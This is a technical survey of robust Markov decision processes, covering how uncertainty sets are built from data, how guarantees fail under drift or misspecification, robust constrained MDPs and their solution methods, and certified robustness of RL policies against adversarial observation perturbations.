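Hoeffding's inequality requires n independent draws from one fixed distribution, with n chosen in advance. Petrik and Russel assume only that each recorded next state follows the true transition probabilities, whatever policy produced the data. An operating log can still violate the conditions of the inequality. For example, if a dispatcher stops using a road after a few bad trips, the number of samples depends on their outcomes. Self-normalised confidence sets, one of the constructions in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, are designed for data gathered this way.

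Drift during collection is harder to repair. Suppose the probability p that the north road is clear was 0.4 for the first 500 trips and 0.9 for the next 500. The estimate is close to 0.65, and its 95 percent Hoeffding interval runs from 0.61 to 0.69, which contains neither true value. Always going north has a stated floor of 2.88, but it earns 1.89 if p returns to 0.4. Collecting more records in the same proportions would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

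Every state-action pair also needs enough visits. In the example with 10 states and 10 actions, a pair with seven or fewer samples has a radius above 2, the largest possible L1 distance, so its uncertainty set includes every possible distribution. Records of normal operation often contain such gaps. Li, Kuhn and Sutter use a machine-maintenance problem in which the historical policy always repairs a machine in its most costly working state, so the records contain no example of what happens when a machine in that state is not repaired.

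The coverage guarantee of Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem depends on a similar condition. In *Robust and Data-Driven Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann explains that the historical policy must visit every state-action pair infinitely often as the history grows. The probability that the region contains the true kernel then approaches 1−β, but the theorem doesn't bound the difference for a history of a given length.

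### Ellipsoids and boxes

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem build their region from the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded history under a given kernel. The region contains every kernel whose log-likelihood is within a cutoff of the highest, with the cutoff taken from the χ² distribution. With many records, the region is close to an ellipsoid centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate. Li, Kuhn and Sutter, citing the 2013 paper, report that such ellipsoids are asymptotically the smallest possible confidence sets.

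*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* points out that an ellipsoid of this kind is non-rectangular because it limits the total error over all states. The link between states comes from the statistics and does not require a common cause.

The smallest uncertainty set doesn't always give the highest guaranteed return. Suppose 100 probabilities, one per state, are unknown. Their estimates have independent, roughly normal errors of equal size, and the return changes in proportion to those errors. The table shows how far the return can fall below its estimate under each set with 95 percent joint coverage. One unit is the fall caused by a one-standard-deviation error in one probability.

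| Uncertainty set | Return depends equally on all 100 | Return depends on only one |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | 112 | 11.2 |
| Box built directly from the records | 347 | 3.5 |
| Smallest box around the ellipsoid | 1,115 | 11.2 |

The ellipsoid is best when many errors matter, because independent errors partly cancel. When only one error matters, the directly built box gives a higher worst-case value. The box around the ellipsoid is never better than either of the others, yet an analyst who applies the robust Bellman equation to the ellipsoid effectively uses this box.

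The main experimental comparison uses a machine-maintenance problem. Li, Kuhn and Sutter report from the 2013 paper that replacing the ellipsoid with its s-rectangular extension raised costs under the kernel that generated the records by up to 30 percent. The sa-rectangular extension raised them by up to 60 percent. Enlarging an ellipsoid can therefore raise costs substantially, but a rectangular set built directly from the same records might have done better than either extension.

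### Bayesian sets for one policy

Petrik and Russel reduce the size of the set in two ways. The first uses a Bayesian model, which combines the records with prior knowledge to produce a probability distribution over possible kernels. They draw many kernels from this distribution and, for each state-action pair, choose the smallest L1 radius around the mean that leaves out less than δ/(|S||A|) of the probability.

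Their second method, RSVF, no longer requires the set to contain the true distribution. Let v be the values that the robust Bellman equation gives for the chosen policy, and let p* be the true distribution at a pair the policy uses. The floor is valid if, at every such pair,

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\ \le\ \sum_{s'}p^*(s')\,v(s')$$

A confidence region ensures this for every possible v, but the floor requires it only for the v that the planner computes. Because v and the set depend on each other, RSVF starts with a guess for v, builds a set that is safe for it, solves the robust MDP and checks whether the set is also safe for the new values. If it isn't, the algorithm adds those values to its list and repeats with a set that is safe for all of them. This process may never end, in which case the analyst can use the first method instead.

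In a test with one state and five possible next states, Petrik and Russel aimed for floors that hold 95 percent of the time. Floors from the Hoeffding radius and from the first Bayesian method never failed in 200 simulated datasets. RSVF's floors failed about 5 percent of the time, which is the rate the target allows. In two complete MDPs none of the robust methods failed, which suggests that even RSVF's floors were lower than necessary.

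These tests drew the true probabilities from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used, so they don't show what happens when the prior is wrong. The smaller RSVF set also has a narrower guarantee, which covers only the policy the algorithm built it for. A Hoeffding region that contains the true kernel gives a valid floor for every policy, so an operator can change the policy and compute a new floor from the same region.

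*Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) continues this approach by looking for the set that gives the highest guaranteed return at a given confidence level. The same circularity arises, because the ideal set depends on the optimal robust values, which in turn depend on the set.

### Transitions that nobody has recorded

If a transition never occurs in the records, its estimated probability is 0. Whether the uncertainty set allows it then depends on the distance. Ho and colleagues study sets based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence and on the Burg entropy, which swaps the roles of p and p̄. The swap reverses the answer:

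| Distance, with radius ρ | Highest probability allowed for an unrecorded transition |
|---|---|
| L1 | ρ/2 |
| Kullback-Leibler, Σ p ln(p/p̄) | 0, whatever the radius |
| Burg entropy, Σ p̄ ln(p̄/p) | 1 − e^(−ρ) |
| Wasserstein | At most ρ divided by the distance to the nearest recorded next state |

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite whenever p gives positive probability to a transition that has zero probability under p̄. Increasing the radius therefore never adds a distribution that allows such a transition.

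Other methods impose the same restriction explicitly. Suilen and colleagues note that researchers often require every kernel in the set to have the same possible transitions, because this keeps some calculations tractable. To make the Hoeffding set less conservative, Petrik and Russel test a version that treats unrecorded transitions as impossible. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) uses total-variation sets with the same restriction in a method that plans by searching a tree of possible futures.

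The restriction is reasonable if the transition is physically impossible, as when a van can't jump between towns. A transition's absence from the records is much weaker evidence that it can't happen. An event with probability 0.003 per step has about a 5 percent chance of never occurring in 1,000 independent samples. If that event permanently breaks the machine that earns 1 per step, it lowers the return from 10 to 9.74 with γ = 0.9, and from 100 to 77 with γ = 0.99. A Kullback-Leibler set around the estimate would still give worst-case returns of 10 and 100.

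### A radius for a changed environment

A confidence region accounts for sampling error in estimating the kernel of the environment that produced the records. As records accumulate, the region shrinks towards that kernel, whether or not the kernel still applies when the policy is deployed. A 95 percent region therefore doesn't give 95 percent confidence about next year's roads unless they behave like the recorded ones.

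Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, distinguish between using the radius to cover sampling error and using it to cover a change in the environment. If the policy runs in the environment that produced the records, the analyst can calibrate the radius to the sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded transitions. If the environment changes because of a new season, a sales promotion, a supplier failure or a move from a simulator to a real machine, N alone does not determine the right radius.

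Even an analyst who knows how much a physical quantity may change can find it hard to choose a radius. Li, Hu and colleagues give the example of customer orders that follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random arrivals. Suppose the average number of orders per day may rise by one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 1.64 if the average rises from 0.1 to 1.1, but only 0.005 if it rises from 100 to 101.

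They propose building the set from a list of kernels instead, such as one each for low, normal and peak demand. At each state, nature can choose any mixture of the listed kernels. The size of the set depends on how much the listed conditions differ, and the analyst doesn't need to choose a radius. The guarantee depends on the list, because it doesn't cover a condition that no mixture matches.

Errors in the model itself also remain, however much data there is. Wiesemann illustrates this with balancing a pole on a moving cart. A policy computed on a grid of 50,625 states kept the pole up for 32.67 seconds per run. The time fell to 2.45 seconds with a coarser grid of 10,000 states, and to 4.68 seconds with estimation errors. Robust policies raised both times to nearly 16 seconds. More records would remove the estimation errors, but the coarse grid would still misrepresent the cart.

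Experiments can hide the problem of choosing a radius for a changed environment. In some tests in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, the agent slips with a different probability from the one in the planner's model. The experimenters set the true probability themselves, so they can choose a radius that covers the true kernel. These tests show how the planner performs when the true kernel is in the set, but an operator doesn't know the true kernel and can't choose the radius this way.

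### Tuning the radius for performance

*Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of samples, shrinking the radius tightens the bound on how far the robust policy falls short of the true optimum but lowers the confidence that the bound holds. With enough samples, an analyst can choose the radius to reach any required accuracy and confidence. This calculation again concerns sampling error.

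A simpler approach is to test the policies that several radii produce and keep the radius whose policy performs best. This can find a good policy, but the radius no longer has a known coverage probability. If the estimate in the dispatcher's problem is p = 0.65 and the interval extends r on either side, the robust policy is always north for every r below 0.15. The stated floor falls from 3.08 at r = 0 to almost 2.37 as r approaches 0.15, but all these radii get the same test score, so the test can't determine which floor is right.

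Records from several past environments are better evidence about change. Suilen and colleagues describe models that use historical data to estimate a probability distribution over the unknown parameters, such as the weather on a random day. An analyst can then look for a policy that is robust against 99 percent of that distribution.

The number of environments limits this method. Suppose the dispatcher knows p exactly for each of the last ten winters, and the next winter comes from the same process. The chance that next winter's p is no lower than the lowest of the ten is 10/11, or 91 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes 19 winters, however many trips the dispatcher recorded in each. This calculation doesn't apply if the climate is changing or someone is deliberately blocking the roads, because the next winter then doesn't come from the same process.

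### How fast the floor gives way

If the true kernel is outside the set, the floor can fail by an amount that depends on the size of the miss. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, and some kernel P in the set is within total variation d of the true kernel P₀ at every state-action pair. For a stationary policy π with floor z over the set,

$$R(\pi,P_0)\ \ge\ z-\frac{\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The bound follows from an identity of the kind that Li, Hu and colleagues use to compare two kernels, which expresses the difference in return as a discounted sum of one-step differences along the run. On each step, P₀ sends at most d of the probability to different states than P does. The values of two states differ by at most 1/(1−γ), and the next state's value is discounted by γ, so each step contributes at most γd/(1−γ) to the difference before further discounting. Taking the discounted sum over all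 steps multiplies this by another 1/(1−γ).

The loss can come close to this bound. Suppose the uncertainty set contains only a kernel under which the machine that earns 1 per step never breaks down, but the real machine breaks down permanently with probability d on each step.

| γ | Stated floor | Miss d | Bound on the loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 3.10 |
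| 0.99 | 100 | 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.01 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 99 | 49.75 |

A miss of one percentage point lowers the return by about 8 percent when γ is 0.9 and by about half when γ is 0.99. A longer planning horizon requires a more accurate set because a small error on each step accumulates over more steps.

An analyst who can put a limit on d can subtract the bound from the floor. If the set is rectangular, it is better to enlarge every pair's set by d and solve the problem again, because the resulting floor is never lower than the one from subtracting. For the machine with γ = 0.9 and d = 0.01, subtracting gives 9.10 and enlarging gives 9.17. Either way, the value of d has to come from evidence about how the environment changes.

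## Guarantees on safety limits rather than average return

Even when the uncertainty set contains the true kernel, a guaranteed minimum return only bounds an average over runs. To limit damage, researchers usually add a cost for unsafe events and require its expected total, which is also an average over runs, to stay below a limit. A limit of 1 per run allows a robot to scrape a wall on every run at a cost of 1. It also allows a robot to work perfectly in 99 runs out of 100 and destroy itself in the other, at a cost of 100. If 100 robots of the second kind each make one run, there is a 63 percent chance of losing at least one.

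### What a limit on expected cost allows

A limit on expected cost gives some protection against disasters. If costs are never negative and their expected total per run is at most b, then by Markov's inequality the probability that a run costs c or more is at most b/c. To guarantee in this way that a cost of 100 or more has a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, the designer would have to lower the limit to 0.01, which would also forbid scrapes, with a cost of 1, in more than 1 percent of runs.

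The designer could instead assign a cost of 1 the first time a run enters a bad state and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, the expected cost equals the probability of failure. But with γ = 0.99, a failure at step 100 adds only 0.37 to the discounted cost, so a limit of 0.01 would allow 2.7 percent of runs to fail at that step.

Other methods constrain the distribution of the cost. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions work that limits a quantile of the cost, so that only a stated share of runs may exceed a threshold. It also mentions the conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst few percent of runs. Over the worst 1 percent, this average is 1 for the robot that scrapes walls and 100 for the one that occasionally destroys itself. *Robust Peak-cost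 Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns limits on the peak cost.

### Separate worst cases for return and cost

Most robust methods still limit the expected cost. Write C(π, P) for the expected discounted cost of policy π under kernel P. A robust constrained MDP is the problem

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P} R(\pi,P)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \max_{P\in\mathcal P} C(\pi,P)\le b$$

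The minimum and the maximum can occur at different kernels. Suppose a van earns 1 for a delivery on time, and the probability of a crash must not exceed 0.02. There are two kernels, one for heavy traffic and one for light traffic:

| Driving | Traffic | Probability of arriving on time | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Heavy | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Fast | Light | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Slow | Heavy | 0.50 | 0.005 |
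| Slow | Light | 0.70 | 0.015 |

Fast driving has its lowest return in heavy traffic. An analyst who checks the crash probability only in heavy traffic finds 0.01 and approves the policy, although the probability in light traffic is 0.05. The best policy within the limit drives fast on one trip in seven. Its worst-case crash probability is exactly 0.02, and it arrives on time with probability at least 0.514.

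Subtracting a penalty for crashes from the reward doesn't remove the problem. With a penalty of λ per crash, fast driving is worth 0.60 − 0.01λ in heavy traffic and 0.90 − 0.05λ in light traffic, so heavy traffic remains the worst kernel for every λ below 7.5. If a training method starts with a small penalty and raises it only when the cost under the current worst kernel exceeds the limit, it will never raise the penalty for fast driving. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failure of robust value iteration on a combined objective to this difference between the worst kernels for reward and cost.

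With the constraint, the agent may also need to remember what happened earlier. Without it, every sa-rectangular set has an optimal stationary policy, meaning one that depends only on the current state. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) gives an example where this fails once the constraint is added. The agent first receives, at random, one unit of either reward or a safety quantity, and then chooses one more unit of either. The expected total of the safety quantity must be at least 1. An agent that remembers what it received can choose the other and collect one unit of each in every run.

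Now suppose the probability of receiving the reward first can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. An agent without memory must choose safety with probability 0.6, because chance may provide the safety unit only 40 percent of the time. Its worst-case reward is then 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The agent has to meet the safety limit under one kernel and is judged on its reward under another, though only one of them can be real. The agent with memory gets the same totals under either kernel.

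Ganguly and Ghosh therefore add the remaining safety requirement to the state. Their algorithm reapplies the constraint at every step where some policy can still meet it. This is stricter than the original constraint because a surplus in one run can no longer make up for a shortfall in another.

### Why Lagrangian methods struggle

The usual way to solve an ordinary constrained MDP is to maximise the Lagrangian, R − λ(C − b), where R is the return, C is the cost and b is the limit on cost, while adjusting the multiplier λ until the policy meets the limit. With a single transition kernel, return and cost are both linear in the discounted share of time spent on each state-action pair. Stationary policies can produce any mixture of these shares, so the achievable pairs of return and cost form a convex set, and the right multiplier recovers the optimal value. In a robust problem, each policy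 has its own worst kernels, and the set of worst-case pairs may not be convex.

Ma and colleagues demonstrate the failure with a two-state example, which could describe a machine and its workshop. The machine earns 1 on every step it runs. On each such step, the operator can request a service, which the workshop grants with a fixed but unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. A service takes up the next step. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the expected discounted number of services must be at least 0.1. The return is lowest when the probability of granting a request is 0.75, but the number of services is lowest when it is 0.25.

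| Probability of requesting a service | Worst-case return | Worst-case services |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.45 | 0.22 |

The best stationary policy requests a service with probability 0.42, but no multiplier λ leads to it, because return plus λ times services is always highest at a probability of 0 or 1. At λ = 2.45 these two policies tie at 2.00, while the 0.42 policy scores 1.97. A Lagrangian method can therefore alternate between never servicing the machine and requesting a service at every opportunity. Ma and colleagues' own figures use a requirement of 1, which no policy in the example can meet, instead of 0.1.

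An operator could choose one of the two extreme policies at random before each run and follow it throughout. This meets the requirement on average and raises the worst-case return to 1.75, but the machine gets no service in 55 percent of the runs.

In ordinary constrained problems, there is no duality gap if some policy meets the limit with room to spare, a requirement known as Slater's condition. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) explains that this condition is not sufficient in the robust case, because convexity can fail.

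Even with the right Lagrange multiplier, a gradient-based search can stop at a policy that isn't optimal. In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) construct a problem with two transition kernels where changing the policy lowers the main cost under one kernel but raises the constrained cost under the other. The search stops where the gradients of these two costs cancel. With γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the Lagrangian there is at least 1.69 above its minimum.

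### The epigraph method and its erratum

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues proposed the epigraph method to avoid adding conflicting gradients. In terms of returns, the algorithm guesses a floor z and searches for a policy whose worst-case return is at least z and whose worst-case cost is within the limit. If the search succeeds, the algorithm tries a higher z, and otherwise a lower one. For the van, the search succeeds at z = 0.50 with slow driving alone. It fails at 0.55 because the van would have to drive fast on half its trips, and its crash probability in light traffic would be 0.0325, which is over the limit. The guesses converge to 0.514. During each search, the algorithm improves whichever requirement the policy currently misses by the most, so it follows only one gradient at a time.

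The paper, published at ICLR 2025, presented this as the first algorithm guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy for a robust constrained MDP. In tests with five constraints, the algorithm found policies within the limits, while Lagrangian methods failed in some settings. But according to an erratum, the main guarantee is incorrect. The outer search over z is sound, but the inner search for a policy can get stuck in a local minimum, as in the three-state counterexample to gradient descent.

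The problem also appears to be hard for any algorithm. In their 2026 paper on that counterexample, Kitamura and colleagues prove that deciding whether any stationary policy meets all the limits is NP-hard, even for sa-rectangular sets. Rectangularity makes it easy to compute the worst case for each cost separately. But the policy has to satisfy every limit, and the recursion can't solve for the largest violation among several costs state by state. The proof uses many constraints, so problems with only one or two may be easier.

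Several other methods have appeared, with guarantees of varying strength:

- Ganguly and colleagues replace the search over z with a single objective. Their method ran about two to six times as fast as the epigraph method on four test problems. They also claim that it finds a nearly optimal policy within the limits after a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Unless the constants in that bound can grow exponentially, the claim appears to conflict with the hardness result, so the proof needs another check.
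- Ma and colleagues' method improves a violated constraint whenever there is one. They corrected their original guarantee, and the new version allows both the loss of return and the violation of the limit to grow with the size of the uncertainty set.
- Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove convergence rates for a method that trains the policy against an adversarial kernel on the Lagrangian.

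Checking a given policy is much easier than finding the best one. If the set is rectangular, an analyst can run the recursion once for the worst-case return and once for the worst-case cost. If the worst-case cost is within the limit, the guarantee holds whatever method produced the policy. Failing to find such a policy doesn't prove that none exists.

### Bounding the probability of a bad state

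Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, is more direct than limiting an average cost. It can put an upper bound on the probability that a run ever reaches a bad state. Analysts often compute this bound with an interval MDP, which gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit.

Let v(s) be the highest probability of failure from state s when the agent follows the safest policy. It is 1 at bad states and 0 at states from which no bad state is reachable. Everywhere else,

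$$v(s)=\min_a\ \max_{P_{sa}\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,v(s')$$

The calculation starts with zero at every state that isn't bad and repeats this step until the values settle. To find the maximum, it gives every next state its lowest permitted probability and then assigns the rest to the most dangerous states first. Suppose an action can lead to a crash with probability 0 to 0.02, to a ledge with probability 0.1 to 0.3, or to safety with probability 0.6 to 0.9. If the probability of failure from the ledge is 0.2, the worst case assigns 0.02 to the crash, 0.3 to the ledge and 0.68 to safety, so the probability of failure is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. Suilen and colleagues note that the verification tools Prism and Storm implement algorithms for robust MDPs.

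This calculation assumes that the intervals at different state-action pairs are independent, so the set is sa-rectangular. If the pairs share a parameter, the resulting bound can be much too high. Suppose a sloping floor makes a robot veer left with probability q at each of two junctions, and right otherwise, where q is between 0.2 and 0.8. The robot hits a shelf if it veers left at the first junction and right at the second. If q is the same at both, the probability of hitting the shelf is q(1−q), which is at most 0.25. With independent intervals, q can be 0.8 at the first junction and 0.2 at the second, so the bound is 0.64. As with the two bridges, the bound of 0.25 holds only if q stays the same for the whole run.

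Small failure probabilities also add up over a long run. If the probability of failure is at most 0.003 per step, the bound is 26 percent over 100 steps and 100 percent over an endless run. An analyst who needs a useful bound for a system that never stops therefore has to choose a time limit and include the number of remaining steps in the state.

The same values can be used during operation to block actions whose worst-case failure probability is too high. This is a form of shielding, which *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses for uncertain models.

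### Training against disturbances linked over time

Researchers usually measure costs in simulation instead of proving bounds when neural networks control robots. *TCRL*, published in February 2026, trains constrained agents to withstand false observations in which each disturbance is linked to the previous one. It keeps the transition kernel fixed.

The method trains an extra network to estimate the worst-case cost. For each state, it bounds the actions the policy might take if an attacker altered the observation within a fixed range, and assumes that the most costly of these actions follows. Training then keeps the estimated cost below a limit. Two other constraints reduce the correlation between successive rewards and prevent sudden changes in their distribution, so that an attacker has more difficulty exploiting patterns in the rewards. The method combines these requirements in a Lagrangian.

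The tests use a simulated ball and a simulated car. In the Circle task, the robot must follow a path around a hazard, and in the Run task it must move fast between two boundaries. The table compares TCRL with two versions of the same basic algorithm, one without robust training and one trained against an attacker that tries to maximise cost but whose attacks aren't linked from one time step to the next. The figures are averages over 50 episodes and ten random seeds.

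| Task | Training | Return, linked attack | Cost, linked attack | Cost, maximum-cost attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | Not robust | 631 | 75.44 | 76.36 |
| Ball-Circle | Maximum-cost attacker | 522 | 25.32 | 8.58 |
| Ball-Circle | TCRL | 709 | 3.84 | 15.56 |
| Ball-Run | Not robust | 1,058 | 241.54 | 10.59 |
| Ball-Run | Maximum-cost attacker | 962 | 29.32 | 4.58 |
| Ball-Run | TCRL | 1,155 | 1.56 | 6.62 |
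| Car-Circle | Not robust | 151 | 2.72 | 25.58 |
| Car-Circle | Maximum-cost attacker | 116 | 2.80 | 2.74 |
| Car-Circle | TCRL | 177 | 2.38 | 7.58 |
| Car-Run | Not robust | 684 | 30.78 | 282.00 |
| Car-Run | Maximum-cost attacker | 598 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Car-Run | TCRL | 900 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

Under the linked attack, TCRL has the highest return and the lowest cost in every task. The paper's largest reported cost reduction, 190.77 times, comes from comparing TCRL on Car-Run with an agent trained against random noise. On the same task, the agent trained against the maximum-cost attacker had a cost of only 0.36, twice that of TCRL.

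The linked attacker was also far from the worst case. In every task, the simpler maximum-cost attacker caused TCRL agents to incur three to four times as much cost. The linked attacker was designed to lower return as well as raise cost, but TCRL agents earned a higher return under its attack than without any attack, for example 900 instead of 760 on Car-Run. Its objective gave more weight to return than to cost, so it would have done better by leaving the observations unchanged.

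A theorem in *TCRL* shows that repeating an exact recursion converges to the worst-case cost when the disturbance at each step stays within a fixed range. The trained network only approximates that recursion, without a proven error bound. The published training formula also takes the minimum future cost over the possible actions, whereas the definition takes the maximum. If the code follows the formula, the network estimates the lowest cost an attacker could cause instead of the highest.

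The reported costs are averages, so they don't show how often a run fails. On Ball-Circle, TCRL's average cost of 3.84 under the linked attack has a standard deviation of 6.45. Either minor violations in many runs or serious ones in a few could produce these figures.

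## Attacks on what the agent observes

False observations, such as those in the TCRL tests, leave the transition kernel unchanged, so a guarantee about transitions doesn't cover them. A guarantee against such attacks needs a model in which the disturbance changes the policy's observation of the true state.

### How a small error becomes a large one

Suppose a robot walks beside a ledge, and a sensor reports its distance from the edge. The policy turns away if the reading is below 0.50 metres and walks on otherwise. At a true distance of 0.49 metres, turning away leads to a fall with probability 0.01, and walking on with probability 0.90. To allow for worn motors, the engineers let every transition distribution shift by up to 0.05 in total variation, so the worst-case probability of a fall at this step is 0.06 in their model. An attacker who adds 2 centimetres to the reading makes the robot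 walk on, which raises the probability of a fall to 0.90.

The false reading has the same effect as a transition change of 0.89, which is the full difference between the outcomes of the two actions. The size of the sensor error hardly matters, as long as the error moves the reading past the point where the policy switches actions. A neural network policy that takes camera images as input has a great many such points, and its engineers rarely know where they are.

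Enlarging the transition set until it covers this effect is a poor remedy. The set would have to allow turning away to be as dangerous as walking on, and turning would then offer the planner no advantage. The robot could instead protect itself easily by turning away whenever the reading is below 0.60 metres. An error of 2 centimetres would then no longer change the action at 0.49 metres. It still could at 0.59 metres, but walking on is harmless there. A model of uncertain transitions can't represent this protection, because its disturbances don't depend on where the policy switches actions.

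### The state-adversarial MDP

Huan Zhang and coauthors introduced a suitable model in 2020, the state-adversarial MDP. For each true state s, it specifies a set 𝒪(s) of readings that the attacker may show the agent, such as all readings within 2 centimetres of the truth. The agent bases its action on the false reading ŝ, while the reward and the next state depend on the true state. The worst-case value of a stationary policy π satisfies

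$$v(s)=\min_{\hat s\in\mathcal{O}(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(\hat s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\bigr]$$

Here the transition kernel P is known, and the worst case is a minimum over the readings the attacker can show the agent. For a fixed policy, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are the permitted readings. In a small model, an analyst can find the exact minimum by solving this MDP iteratively. This minimum also holds against an attacker who reacts to the whole history, because the choice of reading at one state doesn't restrict the choice at another. If the attacker instead has a budget for the whole run, the analyst has to add the remaining budget to the state.

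Finding the best policy is harder. Suppose the exit is on the left in room A and on the right in room B, and the attacker can make either room look like the other. Always going left guarantees success from A but fails from B, and always going right does the reverse. Tossing a coin succeeds half the time from either room. No stationary policy is best from both rooms. Zhang and coauthors proved that this can happen in state-adversarial MDPs. The earlier example of the valley with two linked depots had the same difficulty.

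The possible loss has a bound much like the one for a true kernel that lies outside the uncertainty set. Suppose that false readings change the policy's action probabilities by at most d in total variation at every state, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The return of a stationary policy then falls by at most

$$\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Zhang and coauthors used a bound of this kind to justify penalising a network during training when small changes in the input alter its output.

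### Policy smoothing

For a large network, the exact minimum over false readings is usually infeasible to compute. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) instead prove a lower bound on the return of any policy that adds random noise to its own observations. The proof requires no knowledge of how the policy works.

At each step t, the attacker may add a perturbation ε_t to the observation. The attacker chooses its size and direction freely, subject to a total budget B for the run:

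$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\varepsilon_t\|_2^2}\ \le\ B$$

With B = 1 and 100 steps, the attacker could shift every observation by 0.1 or a single observation by 1. This freedom is important in the video game Pong, where the agent's moves matter most when the ball is close to its paddle.

The agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each new observation, both in training and in use. The analyst then lets it play many runs without an attacker and records how often the total reward reaches some threshold. If the probability of reaching it is p, then under any permitted attack it is still at least

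$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\bigr)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The formula gives these floors:

| Probability without an attack | B = σ/2 | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

More noise raises the floor for a given p, but it also makes the task harder, so p itself falls.

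The analyst bounds the expected return by applying the formula at every threshold. Suppose the score is always 0, 100 or 200. Without an attack, it is at least 100 in 95 percent of runs and 200 in 80 percent, so the average is 100 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.80 = 175. Under an attack with B = σ, these probabilities are at least 0.74 and 0.44, so the average is at least 118.

This method doesn't assume that somebody found the worst attack, because the analyst never looks for one. The measured probabilities still have statistical error. With 10,000 runs, a standard inequality shows with 95 percent confidence that they are all within 1.4 percentage points of the true ones. The analyst subtracts this margin before applying the formula.

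### An attacker who watches the agent

Jeremy Cohen and coauthors published the formula in 2019 for image classification. When Gaussian noise is added to an image x, the classifier receives a draw from a Gaussian centred on x. If an attacker shifts the image by ε, the draw comes from a Gaussian of the same shape centred on x + ε. The most the attack can change the result depends only on how much the two Gaussians overlap, which is determined by the length of ε relative to the noise's standard deviation σ.

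The proof for images does not apply to a run of observations, even if one joins them into one long vector, because the observations arrive one at a time. The noise in the first observation influences the first action, so an attacker who sees that action learns something about the noise and can choose the second perturbation accordingly. The perturbed observations, taken together, then no longer follow a shifted Gaussian, which the proof requires.

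A two-step example shows what an attacker can gain by watching. A robot leans left or right on each step, depending on the sign of its noisy reading, and falls if it leans the same way twice. Both true readings are 0 and σ is 1, so the robot stays up with probability 0.5. The attacker has a budget of 1.

If the attacker has to fix both perturbations in advance, the best plan is to shift both readings by 0.71 in the same direction. The robot then stays up with probability 0.36. An attacker who sees the first lean can save the whole budget for the second reading and push the robot the same way again, which lowers the probability to 0.16. A certificate computed for perturbations fixed in advance could therefore give a lower bound of 0.36 that would not hold against an attacker who reacts.

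For p = 0.5 and B = σ, the smoothing formula gives Φ(−1) ≈ 0.16, which is exactly what the watching attacker achieves. The formula still holds, but it needs a new proof.

The proof for images uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Among all events that have probability p without an attack, the lemma identifies the one whose probability falls furthest under a given attack. Kumar and colleagues extend it to attackers who react:

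1. They show that the attacker gains nothing by randomising, since some fixed choice does at least as much damage as the random mixture.
2. They let the attacker use up the whole budget, which can only lower the worst-case probability.
3. They work backwards from the end of the run. Once everything before step j is fixed, the perturbation at step j is a fixed vector, and the noise still to come is an ordinary Gaussian. The worst-case probability then depends on the size of the shift but not on its direction. It therefore stays the same if the attacker spends all the remaining budget on one coordinate at step j and nothing afterwards.
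4. Repeating this argument back to the start leaves an attacker who spends all of B on one coordinate of the first observation, before there is any action to react to. The comparison is again between two Gaussians a distance B apart.

Kumar and colleagues also construct a one-step task in which an attack reaches the lower bound exactly. A higher bound would therefore require some knowledge of the environment or the policy.

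### What the smoothing certificate leaves out

Earlier certificates each covered a single step. Björn Lütjens and coauthors bounded the values that an agent's network assigns to its actions, which can differ from the rewards the agent collects. Zhang and coauthors certified that the action at a given state stays the same for every perturbation up to a fixed size.

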